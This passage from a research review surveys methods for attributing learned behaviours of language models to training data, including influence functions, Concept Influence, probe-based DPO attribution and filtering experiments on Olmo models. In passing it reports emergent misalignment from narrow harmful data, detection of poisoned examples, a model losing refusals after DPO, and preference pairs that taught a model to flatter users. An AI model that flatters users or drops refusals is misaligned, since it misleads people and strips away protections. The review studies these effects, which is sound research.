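Bao and colleagues report that their method traced facts better than a one-stage influence function did, and they applied it to a small instruction-tuned model, dolly-v2-3b. To save computation, they scored only documents similar in meaning to the query. This is sensible for tracing a fact, but for a disposition it could exclude the indirect evidence before it is scored. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on models fine-tuned with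 five datasets and found almost no correlation between rankings based on gradients and rankings based on similarity of meaning. Filtering documents with one kind of method before ranking them with the other may therefore discard many that the second would have ranked highest.

The assumption that the weights stay close is also more plausible for a short round of instruction tuning than for a modern pipeline. The formula is especially hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training examples. The formula treats those examples as fixed, but a different pretraining corpus would change them as well as the starting weights.

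Researchers could avoid the problem by querying the base model, since comparing two answers requires only their probabilities. But this would tell them only about the base model's disposition. The experiment with negative stories about AI suggests that text that pushes a base model one way may push the finished model the other way.

### Following the path of training

Trajectory-based attribution drops the assumption of an optimum and follows the updates that training actually made. In the simplest form of training, each step subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η. Leaving out example z at step s would change the weights by η times its gradient, and every later step would then shrink or stretch that change. For training on one example at a time, removing z changes the final behaviour by approximately

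ηₛ ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇L(z, θₛ),

where T is the number of steps and Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss at step t. Each step can have a different loss, so in principle the calculation can run from pretraining through instruction tuning and preference optimization.

It also captures the order of the data, which ordinary influence functions ignore. Suppose the one-weight model starts at 0 and takes one step on each data point with a learning rate of 0.5. If the 4 comes first, the model's answer goes to 2, then 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the 4 comes last, the answer ends at 2. Without the 4, the answer would be 0 in both cases, so the 4 changes it eight times as much when it comes last. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that a small amount of text late in training had a larger effect on their base models than ten times as much text spread throughout training.

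In practice, these methods make two large errors. The first, according to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is a mismatch with the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Existing formulas assume the simple rule above, but developers train nearly all language models with AdamW, which averages recent gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared the estimates from both versions with the true effects, which they measured by retraining with one example left out of one update. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects, where 1 is perfect.

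| Model and training | Learning rate | Formula for simple updates | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction tuning | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimizer roughly doubled the correlation in most of these cases. The second error comes from the straight-line approximation. Deng and colleagues found that this error grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining. In small image models, their method ranked the examples within an update almost perfectly when training was about to end, but much less well when most of training remained. Pretraining documents are closer to the second case, since most of pretraining and all of post-training may come after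 them.

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute behaviour to whole stages, use the same kind of approximation and include some features of the optimizer. They also tested whether their method could find poisoned images planted in a training set. It found them when they were concentrated in a few batches, the groups of examples that share an update, but separated them less well when every batch contained some. State media text in a shuffled web corpus is similarly spread across many batches. Scoring individual documents instead of batches would help, but it requires gradients and optimizer records from the whole training path, and even open releases like Olmo 3 mostly provide occasional checkpoints. Attribution along the training path is therefore much more promising for the short final stages, which have fewer examples and little training after them.

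## Attributing learned behaviour to post-training examples

Attribution is easier to check in post-training than in pretraining, because removing the suspected examples and retraining the model takes less compute. For example, OLMo 2's preference data contain 378,000 pairs of answers, and researchers can rerun DPO from the saved instruction-tuned checkpoint. If a behaviour disappears when they remove the suspected examples but not when they remove random ones, the suspected examples were a counterfactual cause of it.

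Researchers still need access to the data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) describes how releasing individual preference pairs, checkpoints and training recipes made such work possible for Goodfire, an interpretability company.

Even with full access, how well attribution works depends on the behaviour. Researchers have traced a change in refusals to particular examples and largely reversed it. Removing examples had much less effect on most of the other ordinary behaviours they tested, including a lean towards China.

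### Replacing the test answer with a trait

An influence function usually measures behaviour by the probability of a particular answer, and many words in that answer are unrelated to the trait under study. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and speech laws. An ordinary influence function traced this answer mainly to training text on subjects such as legal terms and tax relief.

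Their alternative, Concept Influence, measures how far the model's activations point along a direction v that stands for the trait. A common way to find v is to average the activations over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that do not. If a(x) is the list of activations at one layer for a test prompt x, the measure of behaviour becomes v·a(x), and the rest of the influence formula stays the same:

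−∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This takes about as long to compute as an ordinary influence score, but two much cheaper scores follow from it as approximations. Let J(x) be the table of derivatives of a(x) with respect to the weights, and g(z) the gradient of the loss on training example z with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, the score is

−vᵀ J(x) H⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ g(z).

Replacing H with the identity matrix ignores curvature. Replacing J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity as well amounts to assuming that a training step on z shifts the activations in the same way on every text. This leaves −vᵀg(z), where −g(z) is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more probable. Kowal and colleagues estimate that direction by comparing the training answer y with the answer y′ that the model would write itself:

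projection difference = v·[a(y) − a(y′)].

Leaving out the model's own answer gives the simplest score:

vector filter = v·a(y).

For 1,000 training examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, projection difference took 142, and the vector filter took 57, making the filter about 20 times faster than Concept Influence. These times exclude calculating H⁻¹, which only the slow methods need.

The vector filter is fast because it ignores what the model already does. Suppose v stands for siding with China. An essay on trade scores 3.0, but the model's own essay would have scored 2.9. A reply about a border dispute scores only 1.0, but the model's own reply would have scored −1.5. The vector filter ranks the essay higher, although the reply has much more to teach. Projection difference ranks the reply first, with 2.5 against 0.1. (These numbers are invented.)

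### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four datasets, each half ordinary and half harmful. The harmful halves contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical errors. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had a language model rate the answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

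Removing those examples substantially lowered the ratings, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the most influential 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make a model worse than training on all of them. With insecure code, the rating was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

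The low-compute scores worked well when the harmful data resembled the test questions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, where one would least expect a training step to shift the activations in the same way on every text. A preference for a country that a model picked up from coding examples would be a similarly hard case.

They also tried OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Fine-tuning an older Qwen base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. This result shows that much less data can be enough, but it is weaker evidence about attribution. All the evil ratings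 are near the bottom of the scale, and they tended to rise with the amount of training data, so the smaller dataset may explain part of the lower rating.

### Tracing a change in refusals

Testing an attribution method requires examples whose effects are known. Real corpora lack these, according to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), so researchers usually plant them. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Xiao and Aranguri, instead starts from an unwanted change that appeared during ordinary training. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with certain requests that it had refused after instruction tuning.

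The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently. They ran both answers to each prompt through the instruction-tuned model, averaged the activations over each answer's tokens, and subtracted:

b = average of [a(answer after DPO) − a(answer before DPO)].

They did the same for each pair in the DPO data:

d = a(preferred answer) − a(rejected answer).

They then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between b and d. A high value means training on the pair teaches a change like the one DPO produced. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a request and the rejected answer refused it.

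| Change to the DPO data before retraining | Reduction in the unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs (8% of the data) | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap the preferred and rejected answers | 78% |
| Remove the answers of four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

Rankings from a language-model judge and a gradient-based method gave smaller reductions than the probe's rankings, although both did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge.

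The 63 per cent figure better reflects what the top-ranked pairs contributed, because swapping the labels also trains the model towards the opposite preference. Suppose 600 pairs prefer answer A and 400 prefer B. With β = 0.1, the DPO formula multiplies the odds of A by about 58. Removing 100 of the pairs that prefer A lowers this multiplier to about 9. Swapping the labels on those 100 pairs instead makes the split even and lowers it to 1.

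The result for the four source models may be the most useful for tracing geopolitical dispositions. If a model inherited a preference for a country from the models that wrote its training answers, leaving out one source at a time could reveal that preference even if no single example looked suspicious.

A ranking also explains only part of a learned behaviour. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3 and found, as expected, that the top-ranked pair favoured the behaviour and the bottom-ranked pair opposed it. Every ranking has a top and a bottom, so this does not explain why the supporting pairs outweighed the opposing ones. Retraining can show that they did, and a method that predicts the outcome from the whole dataset would come closer to explaining why.

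### Predicting the change before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a preference dataset how DPO would change a model's answers. Before DPO, they ran every preferred and rejected answer in the dataset through the model. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many more interpretable features, and grouped related features together. If a group is active more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, it should become more common in the model's own answers after DPO.

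The researchers tested their predictions with Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for Olmo 3. The predictions explained 90 per cent of the variance in how much each group of features changed (R² = 0.9), and 58 per cent for changes specific to one kind of prompt. Each such kind often made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, and prompts about border disputes might well be as rare. The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for prompts unlike those in the dataset.

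One advantage is that researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the work, describes clusters of pairs that trained the model to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, and to write fan fiction in which fish die from the smell of flatulence. A researcher could search the same kind of output for clusters about particular states.

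Identifying the data behind a behaviour was easier than removing the behaviour. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of these prompt-specific behaviours, only the reduction in invented web links was statistically significant. The model still tended to write questionable fan fiction after they filtered out the matching pairs. They found a much larger cluster of such stories in the instruction-tuning data, so DPO may have amplified something the model had already learned. For the same reason, filtering a single training stage might not remove a model's preference for a country.

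### Behaviours that survived filtering

Rosser and Lee reported a largely negative result in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (July 2026). They started from Olmo 3 7B after midtraining and fine-tuned a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples, 1 per cent of the instruction-tuning data. They studied seven behaviours on which the tuned model differed from the midtrained one:

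- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks
- leaning towards liberal answers
- giving answers aligned with the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with influence functions, probes, other activation-based scores and a language-model judge. They removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after removing examples at random.

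Refusal was the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. For most of the others, no filtering method worked better than removing examples at random. Filtering with a probe appeared to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model was a poor assistant and resembled the midtrained model on every other behaviour too. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing the top-ranked 10 per cent did not reduce how much the model validated feelings.

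The same methods did work when Rosser and Lee planted the cause themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing examples | Bad examples among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
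| Other activation-based score | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

This control is a much easier test than the main experiment because half the examples were bad. It shows that the methods can find relevant examples when they are plentiful and distinctive, but not that they could find a few dozen among 25,000. The influence function removed more bad examples than the activation-based score but had a smaller effect, so the number of bad examples removed is an imperfect measure of success.

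Two further experiments suggest why filtering failed. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the midtrained model only on coding problems, every behaviour except refusal still appeared, though some were weaker. Starting the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay,", a common opening, moved most of the behaviours towards those of the tuned model, but it did not increase refusal, and noticeable gaps remained for formatting and validating feelings. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that Olmo 3 had already learned most of the behaviours as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-like training brings it out. In the terms used earlier, instruction tuning surfaced these behaviours and installed refusal.

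### Objections and a reply

In the comments on the post, one reader called the title mildly misleading, and one of the researchers agreed that the results do not apply to filtering pretraining data. Another reader pointed out that much of Olmo 3's midtraining data resembles its instruction-tuning data, so the model had already trained on similar examples. The researchers replied that they had repeated some of the experiments on the model from before midtraining. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings, but less well than they had expected.

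Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training data without reducing the model's use of bold. A third reader tried to replicate this and found that removing the markers from the right part of the data did reduce it. In the replication, the midtrained model also used bold in 69 per cent of answers, compared with 29 per cent originally. The reader warned that the replication might differ from the original in subtle ways, but a gap that depends so much on the set-up is a poor starting point for attribution.

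A fourth reader had worked on an earlier study in which a hidden preference survived the removal of every example that seemed to express it. This reader suggested that cues for a persona can be spread across the whole dataset in ways that people cannot interpret. One of the researchers thought an expert on the subject could probably have found a slight slant in every example from that study, but considered the explanation reasonable for instruction tuning. In the case of geopolitics, thousands of examples might each favour a country too slightly for a filter to detect.

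The experiment has other limits. The tuned model was only partly an assistant, giving usable assistant answers only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the published Olmo 3 model. The judge's instructions are a particular problem for the lean towards China. The judge was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for habits such as deference, so it may have kept many of the examples about China. The probes and influence functions did no better, although they had no such instruction.

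In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether attribution methods choose the wrong examples or whether removing examples is a weak intervention. They used influence functions to select 2.5 per cent of the instruction-tuning data for four models, aiming to change how often the models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their answers changed the behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting the answers in random examples did.

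Rewriting post-training examples is a useful way to correct a model, but unlike removing them, it does not show what the model learned from the original answers. A new answer trains the model on something the original data did not contain, so its effect shows how much the model can learn from that prompt. If rewriting 500 examples about border disputes made a model neutral, those examples might still have had nothing to do with its earlier preference.

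### A few explicit examples or a side effect

As of December 2026, a search found no study devoted to attributing a political or national leaning to individual training examples. Rosser and Lee's post covers seven behaviours, including one national and one political leaning. Ceron and colleagues compare the political leanings of whole datasets with those of models, without removing any data.

A model could learn a geopolitical leaning from a limited set of relevant examples, as it seems to learn refusal, or the leaning could be a side effect of training the model to act as an assistant. These two explanations predict different results.

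| Experiment | If explicit examples about states are the cause | If it is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all country-related examples and retrain | The leaning moves back towards the base model's | No more change than after random removal |
| Fine-tune on coding problems only | No leaning | The leaning appears |
| Add the country-related examples to the coding problems | The leaning appears | Little further change |
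| Start the base model's answer in the style of an assistant | Little change | The leaning appears |

For the removal experiment, one can express the contribution of the country-related examples as a share of the total shift:

[D(random removal) − D(country removal)] / [D(random removal) − D(base)].

Suppose, again with invented scores, that the base model's log-odds in China's favour are −0.15 and the model retrained after random removal scores +2.80. If removing the country-related examples gives +0.40, they account for 2.40/2.95, or 81 per cent, of the shift. If it gives +2.70, they account for 3 per cent. A low share would not show that pretraining is responsible, because other post-training data, including answers inherited from another model, could be the cause.

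Models probably learn to censor Chinese politics from explicit post-training examples. The censorship often takes the form of refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter out, and Chinese developers have a legal reason to include such examples. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) considers deliberate training as an explanation for DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan, which were more biased in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what would be expected from a corpus effect. The researchers call the deliberate-training explanation speculative and cannot rule out others.

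Broader leanings look more like side effects, at least in Olmo 3, where training on coding problems was enough to bring out both the liberal lean and the lean towards China. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a popular political questionnaire, but that whether the data were political made no particular difference. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models, whatever their country of origin, were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English. A shared corpus explains that pattern more easily than each developer's own examples about China, although the study shows only an association.

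Neither explanation easily accounts for the strong preference for China that Bladon and Bent found in Qwen 2.5. General assistant training alone cannot produce it, since none of the other six chat models clearly favours China. But Qwen also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, which is unlikely to appear in any training example. If explicit examples are responsible, the model must have generalized from them, perhaps using associations from pretraining. Only Alibaba could run the removal experiment, but anyone can fine-tune Qwen's public base model on coding problems and test whether the preference appears.

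Olmo 3's public data would allow the removal experiment if researchers select examples by topic as well as by attribution score. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives some reason to think such a search would work, because it traced many unintended behaviours to identifiable patterns in Tülu 3, another open post-training dataset. Researchers should remove country-related examples from the instruction-tuning and preference data together, and check that each retrained model is still as good an assistant as the original. The leaning could grow if most of the removed examples had taught the model to be even-handed about international disputes, because removing them would expose more of what it learned in pretraining.
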